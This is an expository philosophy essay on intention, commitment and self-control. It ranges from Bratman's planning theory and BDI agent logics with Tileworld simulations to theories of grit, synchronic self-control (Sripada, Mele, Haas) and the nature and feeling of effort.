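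Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, summarise Bratman's distinction between intentions and desires. A desire is only a potential influence on conduct, whereas an intention controls conduct unless something interferes. People rarely have time to work out the best course of action from scratch, so they form intentions in advance and normally don't reconsider them. An intention also guides further thinking. Ruth now has to find a way of getting to the group, and she can rule out incompatible options, such as the shift. Similarly, someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam to give a lecture no longer needs the train timetable.

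Plans usually start out incomplete. In another example from Meyer and colleagues, a person decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring, and over the following months chooses a weekend, books a hotel and picks the 7 a.m. train. The person can build each choice on the earlier ones only because they treat those as settled.

Plans also have to be consistent in a way that desires do not. As Bratman observed, a person can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because no plan containing both could succeed.

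Bratman used this difference in a thought experiment about someone who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and hitting either target earns a reward. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but playing both still improves the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target through skill, they surely hit it intentionally. But if they had intended to hit the first target, then by symmetry they had also intended to hit the second, and a reasonable person doesn't intend two things they know to be incompatible. He concluded that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that, as long as they intended something.

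Intentions have limits as an explanation of sustained pursuit. Someone who spends months applying for two jobs, knowing that they could accept only one, is pursuing both but may intend only to apply, not to get either job.

### The persistent goal

In 1990 two computer scientists, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, set out to specify when an agent may drop a goal to which it is committed. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, wanted principles for designing artificial agents that would also approximate a theory of human action. Their main building block is the persistent goal. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

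- it prefers that *p* be true at some later time;
- it believes that *p* is false now;
- it will continue to meet both of these conditions until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

If *A* stands for the first two conditions together, the whole definition is

PGoal(*p*) = *A* and [*A* until (Bel(*p*) or Bel(never *p*))]

where Bel means "the agent believes that". An agent intends *p* if it has the persistent goal that *p* and also believes that it will bring *p* about through some action of its own.

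"Prefers" has a technical meaning in the first clause. The agent selects some of the futures it considers possible and prefers whatever is true in all the futures it selects, so it counts as preferring anything it believes to be inevitable. If Ruth is certain that it will rain on the day of the exam, she prefers rain in this sense. But under this definition, people don't necessarily intend every side effect they foresee. Someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt need not intend to be in pain.

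The second clause rules out goals that people think they have already achieved, but it is too strict. Suppose Ruth passes as soon as she hands in a good enough paper, and gets her results a month later. During that month she doesn't know whether she has passed, so she no longer believes that she hasn't. She therefore stops satisfying the second clause before she believes that she has succeeded, and by the definition she never had the persistent goal of passing. Meyer and colleagues describe a repair proposed by the logicians Herzig and Longin. The agent need only lack the belief that *p* is true, and its goal is to reach a point where it believes *p*. Creel's *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005) attributes a related problem, about repeated actions, to the computer scientist Munindar Singh. An agent that has just done something believes that it has been done, so it cannot intend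 to do it again straight away.

The third clause contains the commitment. Cohen and Levesque's full version loosens it by adding "or *q*" to the conditions that end the goal, where *q* is some other reason to drop it. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has a reason to.

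This release condition makes the definition more realistic but less informative, because Cohen and Levesque left *q* open. Karl stopped after a week, with the exam still to come. If only the university cancelling the exam can release him, he was never committed to passing. If an evening of good football can also release him, he kept his commitment. An observer who chooses *q* after seeing when Karl stopped can therefore classify him as either committed or uncommitted.

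### Whether intentions reduce to goals and beliefs

Bratman argued that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. Cohen and Levesque then defined them in terms of belief, preference, time and action, a move that Meyer and colleagues call surprising. Their definition helps defenders of the goal-belief account because it treats an intention as a goal with a certain kind of future, together with a belief about how that future will come about.

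However, the definition requires Ruth's goal to last without explaining why it would. It also makes a student's commitment in the first week depend on what happens in the second. Ruth and Karl could have been in the same state of mind on the first Monday, yet only Ruth would have had a persistent goal. This is awkward for a realist, who thinks a commitment is something in a person that causes them to carry on. In a later logic called KARO, which Meyer and colleagues also present, persistence depends on the agent's current state. The agent keeps an agenda of actions, and as long as it intends an action for some purpose, it cannot remove that action from the agenda.

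Philosophers had proposed reducing intentions to desires and beliefs well before this. Bratman names Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland. On a simple reduction, Ruth intends to go to the Tuesday group if she wants to go at least as much as she wants to do anything incompatible with going, and believes that she will go. This accounts for her choice between two equally good groups, because after picking Tuesday she believes that she will go to that group, which she didn't believe before. Sinhababu used the same sort of belief to explain why people seldom make conflicting plans.

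But Ruth needs some basis for this belief, and her evenly balanced desires give her no grounds for predicting Tuesday. She expects to go on Tuesday because she has decided to. A reductionist can reply that deciding is a brief event that leaves only the belief behind. If so, her plan should weaken as her confidence does. Suppose the Tuesday bus proves unreliable and she begins to doubt she will get there most weeks. Many people in her position would still intend to go and would look for a lift. Bratman allowed for this, since he thought someone could intend to hit a target while doubting that they would.

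A reductionist could explain her search for a lift by her desire to attend a group, but switching to Thursday would satisfy that desire just as well. In the 1984 paper, Bratman described his own case against reduction as indirect. He sketched a theory that treats intentions as distinct from desires and beliefs, and counted its plausibility as evidence that they are distinct. Someone who values simplicity as much as Petersson does could therefore accept every observation about planning and still maintain that a more complicated set of desires and beliefs would explain them.

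### Kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, took Bratman's side and gave intentions equal status with beliefs and goals. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention.) This allowed them to vary how an agent holds on to its intentions while leaving the rest of the theory alone. They described three strategies:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded.
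- A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An open-minded agent gives up if it believes that it has succeeded or if it no longer has the goal.

If the university cancelled the exam, a blindly committed student would keep revising for it, while a single-minded or open-minded student would stop. An open-minded student would also stop if they decided that statistics was not worth knowing.

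Single-minded commitment resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal but is easier to drop. An agent with a persistent goal can give up only if it believes that it will never succeed, whereas a single-minded agent can give up once it stops believing that it can succeed. After a bad mark, Karl might no longer believe that he can pass but not be convinced that he can't, which is probably common in discouragement. Single-minded commitment would then allow him to stop, while a persistent goal would require him to continue.

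Rao and Georgeff also represented the future as a tree of possible courses of events, which helps with a puzzle about confidence. In the puzzle, a girl called Little Nell is in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her and is confident that the plan will work, so the rescuer infers that she will be safe and drops the intention as no longer necessary. If the future is a tree, the rescuer believes only that some branches lead to her safety. She dies on other branches, so the rescuer still has a reason to save her.

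### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers have used simulations to investigate when an agent does better by keeping to its plan. In a program called Tileworld, an agent moves tiles around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by filling holes. Objects appear and disappear at a rate that the experimenter sets. Planning takes time, so the grid may change before the agent has finished.

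In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared two kinds of agent in a simplified Tileworld. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, describes a cautious agent that made a new plan at every change, as classical decision theory recommends, and a bold agent that kept to its plan and reconsidered only at crucial moments. The experiments showed that commitment could make an agent more effective. Georgeff and colleagues add that an agent that never reconsidered would do better than the cautious one in a slowly changing world, but would quickly do worse as the pace of change increased.

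How much an agent gains from boldness depends on how long planning takes. Suppose a delivery takes ten moves, each lasting one tick of the simulation's clock, and three changes that don't affect the delivery occur along the way. If making a new plan takes five ticks, an agent that replans after each change needs 25 ticks instead of ten. If planning took no time, that agent would lose nothing by replanning and would gain whenever a change did affect the delivery.

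In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and earned more for filling a hole with a tile of the same shape. Pollack tested each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change in 51 trials of 80,000 ticks, or 7,854 trials in all. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed always stopped to consider any change it noticed.

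More committed agents tended to score higher, although past a certain point extra commitment made no difference. Pollack tested the gap between the most and least committed agents with a *t*-statistic, which compares a difference with the variation between trials. The statistic was 1.1 at the slowest rate of change, rose to 7.0 at a rate of 20, and fell to 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60. The difference was statistically significant everywhere except at the two extremes. In the slowest world there was usually time to think, and scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

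Pollack explained the rise and fall by two effects that both grow as the world speeds up. Time spent thinking does more harm because the agent has less time to respond, which favours commitment. Missing an opportunity also does more harm, because an agent that can complete only a few tasks needs each one to be valuable, and this weighs against commitment.

The agents in these trials had the same goals but differed in how readily they reconsidered, so someone who knew how committed they were, as well as what they wanted and could see, would have predicted their scores better than someone who knew only their wants and what they could see. A defender of the goal-belief account could answer that an agent could take the time spent thinking into account and choose to reconsider less whenever that would improve its results. But working out whether it is worth thinking also takes time, and a standing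 tendency to carry on avoids that calculation. The simulations show that such a tendency would be useful, but they don't show that people have one. In the discussion with Georgeff and colleagues, Pollack describes commitment as possibly one mechanism among many for narrowing down options. People in experiments also persist with goals for longer than is useful to them, which we would not expect if the tendency were purely useful.

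### Temptation and discouragement

The agent in Tileworld faces no temptation, but Karl may know on Sunday that he will want to stop studying when the match starts on Wednesday. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton used the word "resolution" for an intention formed to withstand such inclinations. He thought that weakness of will is revising a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's own judgement of what is best, as the older view holds. If Karl persuades himself at kick-off that a night off would do him good and stops studying, he acts on his judgement but is still weak-willed in Holton's sense, because he has reopened the question that his resolution was meant to close. Susie, who went back to Robert in Sinhababu's example, may have done the same. People keep resolutions mainly by not reconsidering them, which Holton thought takes willpower.

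Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that many people give up for good because they no longer expect to succeed, and that temptation is often the wrong explanation. A graduate student who leaves academia after a series of rejections hasn't given in to an urge, since urges pass and people who give in to them can go back to work the next day. Morton and Paul cite a spatial reasoning experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker. Men usually do better than women on such tests, but the gap almost disappeared when participants had to answer every question. This suggests that less confident people had been giving up on questions they could have answered, though giving up on a test question is very different from abandoning a career.

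Refusing to reconsider is a poor response to this kind of discouragement, because people often ought to quit and can't tell when without looking at the evidence. Bratman himself thought that people should reconsider a plan when the world differs in relevant ways from what they expected. Berislav Marušić proposes instead that people who have sincerely resolved to do something that is up to them should not use evidence of difficulty to predict whether they will do it. Morton and Paul reply that someone starting a PhD doesn't yet know whether finishing is up to them, and that setbacks are evidence about whether it is.

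Their own proposal is that committing to a goal should raise a person's evidential threshold, which is how much evidence the person needs before changing their mind. This could matter in the students' formula, where medium effort is best only above a 45% chance of success. Suppose Ruth and Karl both start at 60% and both fail the same three practice papers. An observer with nothing at stake might lower the estimate to 55%, then 50%, then 40%. If Karl reasons like the observer, he cuts back to low effort after the third paper. Ruth's threshold is higher, so she stays at 60% for now. She still uses the papers to decide what to revise, and she remembers the failures. If she keeps failing, she will eventually lower her estimate sharply.

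Morton and Paul think that Ruth and Karl could both be rational. In their view, evidence about a distant goal often leaves room for more than one reasonable conclusion. When several ways of reasoning are acceptable responses to the evidence, usefulness may decide between them, though it cannot excuse delusion. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes already has conclusive evidence that they won't become a world-class runner, and raising the threshold now does not remove that evidence.

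Morton and Paul do not recommend high thresholds to everyone. A poor student who sticks with a course and fails it may lose their funding and have to leave college, so it may be better for them to respond quickly to bad signs. Psychologists have found that people who score highly on grit are more likely to complete initial training at West Point, the American military academy, but Morton and Paul note a meta-analysis that casts doubt on the size of such effects.

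On this account, goals and beliefs alone don't explain why Ruth works harder than Karl, even though the immediate cause is her greater optimism. She and Karl had the same goal, the same estimate and the same evidence. She ended up more optimistic because her commitment raised the threshold, which governs how her beliefs change and isn't itself a belief about the exam. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects to this dependence on commitment, arguing that Morton and Paul overlook the significance of freedom and so have trouble coordinating a person's deliberation before committing with their deliberation afterwards. For example, one bad essay may be enough to put a student off choosing English, while the same mark in physics should hardly trouble her once she has chosen physics.

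In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, Rioux (2022) describes a case that thresholds cannot explain. Gabriel and Jules have each spent two years on a first novel, and the same six publishers have rejected both. They want success equally, agree that it is unlikely, and have equal willpower and equal resilience towards evidence, but Jules gives up and Gabriel carries on. Rioux attributes the difference to hope, which directs Gabriel's attention to how good success would be and away from the odds.

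Rioux uses Lara Buchak's version of decision theory, in which people can weigh the same chances differently. Suppose publication is worth 100 to each man, failure is worth nothing, the chance of success is 10%, and an ordinary job is worth 15. The usual calculation gives writing a value of 10, so both should stop. In Buchak's theory a person may give a 10% chance a weight of, say, 0.3, which makes writing worth 30. Morton and Paul had considered attitudes to risk and found them insufficient for two reasons. They objected that a formula for risk doesn't explain what in a person's psychology makes them tolerate it, and that cautious people can have grit too. Rioux's point about attention answers the first objection, but it does less to explain why someone who dislikes gambling would persist.

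### Whether a commitment gives someone a reason

Ruth had no more reason to choose Tuesday than Thursday. It seems odd that picking Tuesday could give her a reason to stick with it, because then people could create reasons for foolish actions by deciding to do them. But if her choice gives her no reason to stay, there is nothing wrong with changing groups every week, and she may learn less than she would have by staying in either. Morton and Paul cite John Broome's example of Abraham, who takes Isaac back and forth to the mountain and so displeases both God and his son.

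Philosophers have looked for a reason to stick with a plan once one has made it. Christine Korsgaard and others hold that making something one's end is itself a reason to pursue it, provided the end is permissible. T. M. Scanlon points to ordinary considerations, such as the trouble of reconsidering and the expectations of other people. For example, the group may be counting on Ruth to turn up. Scanlon's answer doesn't assume that commitment has a special power to create reasons, but it gives Ruth no reason to keep a plan that nobody else knows about and that she could easily change.

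Bratman's replies apply even when a person would lose nothing by switching plans. He argues that people who tend not to reconsider their plans generally achieve more of what they want and cooperate better with others. This justifies the tendency, but a critic can still ask why Ruth should follow it when she would lose nothing by switching. Bratman later argues that, under certain conditions, a person who keeps to a plan governs their own life over time better than one who drops it, and that this self-governance is good in itself. Because self-governance is only one good among others, it could settle a choice between two equally good study groups without giving anyone much reason to carry out a foolish plan.

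In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff discusses a bolder condition, citing the philosopher David Gauthier. Suppose Ruth will test Karl on probability this week only if he commits to testing her on regression next week. When his turn comes, he will already have had her help and would rather watch football. Under this condition, he may still rationally keep his word, provided he expects his life to go better by keeping it than if he had made no commitment.

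Even if one of these answers is right, Morton and Paul think it would not help someone who has lost hope. In the students' numbers, if Ruth comes to expect only a 40% chance from medium effort, keeping her commitment has to be worth more than 5 to make that effort her best choice, and at 35% it has to be worth more than 10. So the reason would have to get stronger as her confidence fell. This all concerns whether she ought to continue, and her intention could explain why she does continue even if it gives her no reason to.

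### Keeping an intention without acting on it

Bratman wrote of starting his car, "My intention to start it clearly does not guarantee that I do." Formal theories of intention have had difficulty with this gap between intending to do something and doing it. Cohen and Levesque proved that under certain conditions an agent's persistent goals eventually come about. According to Creel, Singh showed that the conditions were inadequate and suggested that the theorem implies the goals come about even if the agent doesn't try.

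Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent is similarly guaranteed to believe eventually that it has succeeded. This follows from the assumptions that the agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded and that no intention lasts forever. Neither assumption requires the agent to do any work. Rao and Georgeff also considered an axiom by which an agent performs every basic action it intends to do next, but Meyer and colleagues find this too strict, since an agent may put things off. Other logicians have added attempts to the theory, so that an agent succeeds if it attempts something it is able to do. This still doesn't explain how an agent gets from intending to attempting, which many students fail to do.

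Morton and Paul point out that a person can give in to weakness of will evening after evening without giving up a goal. If the latest evening was a lapse, the person must still have a goal to lapse from. So Karl, who everyone thought had quit in the second week, may have intended all along to pass. He knows he hasn't passed yet, thinks he still can, and has turned down a holiday that would clash with the exam. He has even planned which practice paper to do tonight, though he goes to bed without doing it.

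## The view that effort is a separate exercise of control

With the practice paper in front of him and the match about to start, Karl could have kept his eyes on question one instead of the television. Some philosophers think this would have taken an exercise of control over an impulse he felt at that moment, in addition to his goal, his beliefs and his plan. They call this synchronic self-control. Diachronic self-control deals with impulses that haven't arisen yet, as when Karl gives his flatmate the television remote on Monday so that he can't watch on Wednesday. His goals and beliefs easily explain why he does that, because on Monday he cares more about passing than about football, though by kick-off on Wednesday he may not.

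### The puzzle of synchronic self-control

Sripada sets out the difficulty with the case of Sally, who is on a diet and having dinner with friends when the dessert cart arrives. Suppose she now wants a slice of key lime pie most. By the Law of Desire, she will eat it, and she won't try to stop herself, because stopping herself isn't what she most wants. If she still most wants to keep to her diet, the same law implies that she will, so she doesn't need willpower. Willpower therefore seems impossible in the cases where people need it.

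One reply to the puzzle is to deny that a person who resists the pie ever wanted it most. Altehenger, in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, lists Sinhababu among those who reject the puzzle's description of what a tempted person wants. This reply needs evidence of what Sally wanted most other than the fact that she left the pie, or the Law of Desire would fit any choice she made.

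Most of the other replies accept that Sally can want the pie most and still resist it, and try to say how.

### Thoughts that merely occur

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith, the same Smith who defended the Humean theory of motivation, kept the law and concluded that self-control isn't an action. In their example, Frog and Toad are eating freshly baked cookies. They want to be healthy more than they want pleasure, and they know that cookies won't make them healthy, but the sight and smell are so vivid that they most want to eat another. Then they find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat that will curdle in their stomachs, and they stop wanting more. They didn't summon these thoughts, which may come to them naturally or because they trained themselves to have them. No desire had to motivate the thoughts, so the law still holds. *Synchronic Self-Control is Always Non-Actional*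 (Kennett and Smith 1997) extended this account to every case.

In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas explains that the thoughts allow Frog and Toad's desire for health to produce a desire for the means to health. In Smith's later example, John has to take the same step before he will exercise.

Sripada accepts that habits of thought explain some self-control, but objects that people normally choose to use willpower and that using it feels like doing something. Frog might urge himself to push the cookies out of his mind, which would be pointless if he could only wait for a helpful thought. Watzl, in *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, adds that such thoughts are hard to tell apart from luck. A person who leaves a cookie because they suddenly remember their overdue taxes hasn't controlled themselves. Kennett and Smith could answer that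 self-control comes from a reliable disposition, whereas the memory of the taxes was an accident. But people can also shift their attention on purpose. A concertgoer does this to pick out the flute in an orchestra, and Karl could do the same when the match starts.

### A side action

Alfred Mele argued in two papers in the 1990s, including Mele (1998), that Kennett and Smith underestimate what people can do intentionally. His answer starts from the fact that people can do more than one thing at once. In his example, Ian is watching golf on television when he thinks he ought to be painting the shed. He keeps watching, but orders himself to get off his butt and paint. Watching stops him from painting but not from talking to himself, so his desire to give the order only has to be stronger than his desire not to give it. He gives the order while still watching golf, which is what he most wants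 to do, and the order then gets him out of his chair. The principle about motivation that Mele defends in a later paper allows for this, since people can try to do what they are most motivated to do while intentionally doing other things.

However, since keeping quiet helps the golf and giving the order helps the painting, we would expect Ian to want to keep quiet more if he wants the golf more. Mele replies that someone who strongly wants an end doesn't always want the means to it as strongly. Ian is paying attention to the golf and not to the option of keeping quiet, and when the order occurs to him he may be picturing his wife's surprise at a freshly painted shed. Sripada finds this implausible because it explains willpower by the same narrow focus on attractive things that produces temptation. People who resist temptation usually seem to take a wider range of things into account.

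Sripada's main objection is that people can resist a desire for a long time. In Sripada's example, Mike has been terrified of blond Labradors since one bit him as a child. He is sitting on his boss's sofa when her Labrador comes in and paws at his legs. For the few minutes until she takes the dog away, he most wants to run, but he stays where he is. Ian's order works by changing what he most wants, so it can't explain a case in which that never changes. Haas thinks Sripada somewhat overstates the limits of Mele's view but agrees about this one. Mele's defenders could still ask how anyone would know that Mike's desire to run remained his strongest, since the example stipulates it.

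Altehenger (2021) argues in *The Mismatch Problem* that Mele's solution also faces a "mismatch problem" serious enough to undermine it, and that dividing the mind, as Sripada does, can avoid this problem.

### A divided mind

In his 2012 paper, Sripada divides motivation into two systems. The deliberative system weighs reasons and produces desires that match the person's judgement about what to do. The emotional system reacts quickly and automatically to things like dogs and desserts, and its desires can persist after the person has judged them misguided. Only the deliberative system can exercise willpower, and only its motives count for or against doing so. Mike's desire to run is his strongest, but because it comes from the emotional system, it has no weight in determining whether he exercises control.

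Emotional desires can still affect behaviour in other ways. Jill resists salty snacks every afternoon but fails on a day when she has missed breakfast and lunch. Jack knows from experience that he would try to resist a pie and fail, so he decides to spare himself the effort and eats it. His decision would fit the students' formula, since he expects resisting to take a lot of effort and have little chance of success. Mack sees a Labrador and runs before he has time to consider controlling himself.

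Sripada also has to explain how a weaker desire can win. Desires usually compete by their own strength, for example by drawing attention to their objects or making them look appealing. But a desire can also set off processes that suppress its rival, and the result then depends on how powerful those processes are. Sripada compares this to a forklift. A driver who wants to raise a heavy load only has to want it enough to press a button, because the forklift, not the desire, supplies the power to lift it.

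Suppose Sally's desire for the pie has a strength of 10 and her desire to keep to her diet has a strength of 6. If only these strengths mattered, she would eat the pie. But if the weaker desire triggers suppression that reduces the pull of the stronger one by 5, to 5, she leaves the pie. Sripada imagines that the next day someone slips her a pill that weakens only the suppression. If the suppression now reduces the pull by only 2, to 8, she eats the pie, although she wants both things as much as before and has tried to resist in the same way.

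This is a strong argument for treating control as separate, because Sally acts differently on the two days while her goals stay the same. The pill is imaginary, but patients who stop exerting themselves after brain damage may be real examples of something similar. A defender of the goal-belief account could reply that the pill changes only an ability, and that the account already uses abilities to explain whether people succeed. That defence worked better for Ruth's exam result, because Sally's suppression happens before she acts and determines what she intentionally does, not just how well it turns out.

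Sripada argues that Sally herself resists the pie even if only part of her mind does, though some people might object. Nearly every action, he says, draws on only some of a person's motives, and Sally's resistance belongs to her because it reflects what she values. Similarly, we blame a callous man for forgetting his wife's birthday because his forgetting reflects what he cares about, even though the fault lay in one part of his memory.

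### Why such control might be impossible

Haas accepts that the mind has several systems for making decisions but concludes that nobody can resist their strongest desire. Research on decision-making suggests there are at least three. The hardwired system makes an agent approach rewards and withdraw from threats. The habitual system stores how well actions have turned out before, and the deliberative system works through possible futures, as a chess player does. Experimenters can distinguish habit from deliberation by making a reward less desirable, for instance by overfeeding an animal. If the animal still works for the food, it is acting out of habit.

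These systems can disagree, so something has to determine which one controls the action. On the model Haas favours, each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is likely to be. The system with the highest estimated accuracy then completes its evaluation and directs the action, while the others shut down. On a familiar Wednesday evening, Karl's habitual system might be selected. His deliberative system's preference for studying would then have no further influence, so it couldn't stop him from watching the match. If the deliberative system were selected instead, he would study without having a stronger desire to overcome. Haas thinks people can still control very strong desires, especially if they understand how their own minds make these choices.

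Haas criticises Sripada's theory because it has no such rule and so seems to allow Sally to decide both to eat the pie and not to eat it. But Haas's own argument depends on the losing systems shutting down. Haas cites behavioural and neural evidence for the rule, while noting that researchers have proposed alternatives. In many laboratory tasks, people follow their instructions while still feeling an impulse to do something else. The argument also assumes that philosophers should build their accounts of action systematically around behavioural and neural findings, a principle that Haas favours but does not defend.

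### Response pulses and control actions

Participants in the Stroop task know they have to name the colour of the ink and are highly motivated to do it. But this knowledge and motivation don't prevent an impulse to say "green" when they see the word GREEN in red ink. They have to override the impulse every time, even after hundreds of trials. Sripada (2020), in *The atoms of self-control*, builds a new theory of self-control from cases like this.

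He calls the impulse a response pulse. It typically lasts hundreds of milliseconds and affects one psychological mechanism, such as attention or memory, which will produce the response unless something intervenes. The pulse arises regardless of the person's goals, and when it conflicts with them it feels like a pull. Other tasks produce different pulses. In one, participants press a button whenever they see a letter other than X, which happens about nine times out of ten. They develop a habit of pressing and have to suppress it when an X appears. In another, participants learn to associate ROACH with ORDEAL and then have to see ROACH without thinking of ORDEAL.

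A control action is a brief mental act that keeps a response pulse from producing its response. Sripada describes three main families of control actions, which inhibit movements, redirect attention, and suppress memories or thoughts. Experiments suggest that to stop a movement, a person has to start a separate process that suppresses it, rather than simply ceasing to make it.

On this theory, the impulse to read the word keeps returning because the mechanisms that produce response pulses can't use working memory, which keeps information available for immediate use and holds the instruction to name the ink. They keep responding as years of reading have trained them to. The mechanisms that produce control actions can use working memory. When another mechanism detects a conflict, the brain weighs the benefits of possible control actions against their drawbacks, as in the theory of the expected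 value of control. The person decides to perform one when the evidence in its favour reaches a threshold.

Sripada argues that resisting anger or a craving, which can take hours, is more like a Stroop trial than it seems, because these states influence action largely by producing streams of response pulses. In his example, a man returns to his cubicle after his boss and co-workers humiliate him at a meeting. He keeps noticing his co-workers' voices, remembering the meeting and fantasising about revenge, and the idea of telling off his boss now seems deeply satisfying. He can bring his attention and thoughts back each time they wander, but he can't directly switch off the biases his anger produces, just as a Stroop participant can't switch off the habit of reading. Self-control is therefore a skilled sequence of control actions. The man has to perform the right ones at the right times and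 strengths for as long as his anger keeps producing pulses.

If this is right, Karl feels a pull whenever he hears the crowd through the wall, and what he decides at kick-off doesn't settle the matter. He could resist the pull forty times and give in the next time, even though he still wants to pass just as much.

Sripada supports the theory by showing that common ways of managing emotions consist of control actions. Hiding an emotion involves inhibiting movements, and distracting oneself involves redirecting attention. Reappraisal, which means reinterpreting a situation, seems to depend partly on suppressing the memories behind the original interpretation.

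The theory also predicts that people who do badly on tasks like Stroop will have worse self-control in daily life. Large meta-analyses have found that people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder score substantially lower than others on several such tasks, but correlations between task scores and self-control are more modest in the general population. Sripada suggests that the tasks may be too easy to measure ordinary differences, or that those differences may hardly matter outside the laboratory. Either explanation could be true, but both make the theory compatible with weak correlations, so this evidence supports it less than a strong correlation across the whole population would.

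Sripada reserves the term "self-control" for this effortful process. In his examples, Bo relieves an itch with calamine lotion, and Jo, who is too claustrophobic to enter a crowded theatre but also terrified of clowns, hires a clown to chase her in. Neither is exercising self-control on his account, so people may achieve a lot without much of it. Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, question the common view that people who score highly on self-control are unusually good at resisting desires. They test whether such people are instead more selective about which desires they act on. If so, Ruth might study regularly because she saves television for evenings when she has no work, rather than because she is good at ignoring it.

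The 2012 theory tied control closely to a person's judgement about what is best. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that people can use self-control to carry out any intention, including one they think is wrong. In an example of Mele's, Bruce's friends pressure him into agreeing to break into a house against his better judgement, and he then needs self-control to go through with it despite his fear. Koi adds the case of Jenny, a professional athlete who has concluded that retiring would be best but keeps training through the pain. On this view, self-control still requires an intention, but it is a general-purpose ability, so someone can be good at it and bad at choosing what to use it for.

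### What effort is

*Efforts and their Feelings*, by Bermúdez and Massin, compares three theories of effort, based on force, resources and intensification. The force theory holds that making an effort means exerting a force to reach a goal, usually against some resistance. Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, defends it for physical effort by finding faults in other definitions. One definition, from exercise physiology, is bodily movement that is caused by muscles and uses energy. A knee-jerk reflex fits this definition but isn't an effort, while someone who strains to raise a tied hand makes an effort without moving it. A definition based on activity in the cerebral cortex would rule out efforts by fish and octopuses. Dictionaries call effort "strenuous" exertion, but define "strenuous" in terms of effort.

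The force theory needs to explain why the same task is harder for some people than for others. Lifting a 50-newton pumpkin takes the same force from a child as from an adult. Researchers often divide that force by the most the person can exert. If the child can manage 100 newtons and the adult 500, the child is using half of their strength and the adult a tenth. Bermúdez and Massin suggest that difficulty depends on the force together with the person's abilities, tiredness and skill. Mental effort is a bigger problem, because Sally exerts no muscular force when she resists the pie. To cover her effort, the theory would need a general account of forces that includes psychological ones, which Bermúdez and Massin think is possible.

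On the resource theory, making an effort means using a limited resource to reach a goal. For physical effort this resource is energy, and Massin thinks this definition covers the same cases as the force theory, since physicists can express classical mechanics in terms of either force or energy. Massin still prefers force, because it accounts for resistance and because people have receptors in their skin, muscles and tendons that detect it, but researchers have found none that detect energy. The resource theory also has trouble explaining difficulty, as one person may find it easier than another to give a task their full attention. To explain mental effort, its proponents also have to identify the resource people use.

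Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that willpower runs down with use, an effect they called "ego depletion". On this view, Karl might be unable to study in the evening because he has spent all day being polite to customers. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control while another does an easier task, and then both groups do a demanding task. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments and found that the depleted groups did worse by an average of 0.62 standard deviations. But in 2016 Hagger and others reported a difference of only 0.04 after repeating one version of the experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported a difference of 0.06 from 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Neither result was statistically significant.

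The idea influenced philosophers, including Holton, but Bermúdez and Massin say that researchers now largely regard it as a failed paradigm. Attempts to confirm a related theory, that self-control uses up glucose, have also failed. People who seem depleted do better on the second task if the experimenter offers them an extra incentive, which is easier to explain if they are choosing how hard to try than if they have run out of willpower. A resource can also be limited without running out. For example, even well-rested people can attend to only a few things at once.

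On the intensification theory, which Bermúdez and Massin call the mediation account, effort is what brings an agent's performance closer to the best it can do. Someone who can run at 20 km/h but is running at 10 can speed up by making more effort. In the full version of the theory, effort is intensifying a mental or physical activity in order to meet a goal. This explains why the pumpkin is harder for the child, who has to get closer to their limit, and it covers mental effort without assuming that any resource runs out.

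The theory assumes that more effort leads to better performance, which isn't always true. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Someone can try hard to work out the price of the ball and still miss the answer, which is five cents. Athletes with "the yips" do worse because they deliberately try to control movements they should make automatically. Defining effort as intensification is also a problem, because effort can begin at the same moment as the activity. A sprinter leaving the starting blocks makes an enormous effort before there is any running to intensify.

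As Bermúdez and Massin point out, all three theories treat effort as action aimed at a goal. Without a goal, exerting a force or using energy would no more be an effort than a knee jerk is. Effort therefore depends on goals, but this doesn't mean goals determine how much effort an agent makes.

### The feeling of effort

An action can be an effort without feeling like one. If Bob carries a heavy bag home and starts to feel the strain after 90 seconds, it seems natural to say that he was making an effort all along. Bermúdez has nevertheless proposed defining an effort as an action that comes with a feeling of effort. This would cover both physical and mental effort, but it implies that Bob's effort starts only after 90 seconds. On a refined version of the definition, this is the right result, because his walk becomes an effort only when he chooses to continue despite the feeling.

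Researchers disagree about where the feeling of effort comes from. An old view is that people feel their muscles contracting, and a rival view is that they feel the brain's commands to the muscles. When experimenters used epidural anaesthesia to block signals from the muscles, participants still reported more effort as they exerted themselves more, which supports the second view. Another theory is that the feeling comes from a mismatch between the brain's command and the feedback from the body. That theory makes effort too much like a sense of failure, since a short, intense effort can succeed completely and still feel hard.

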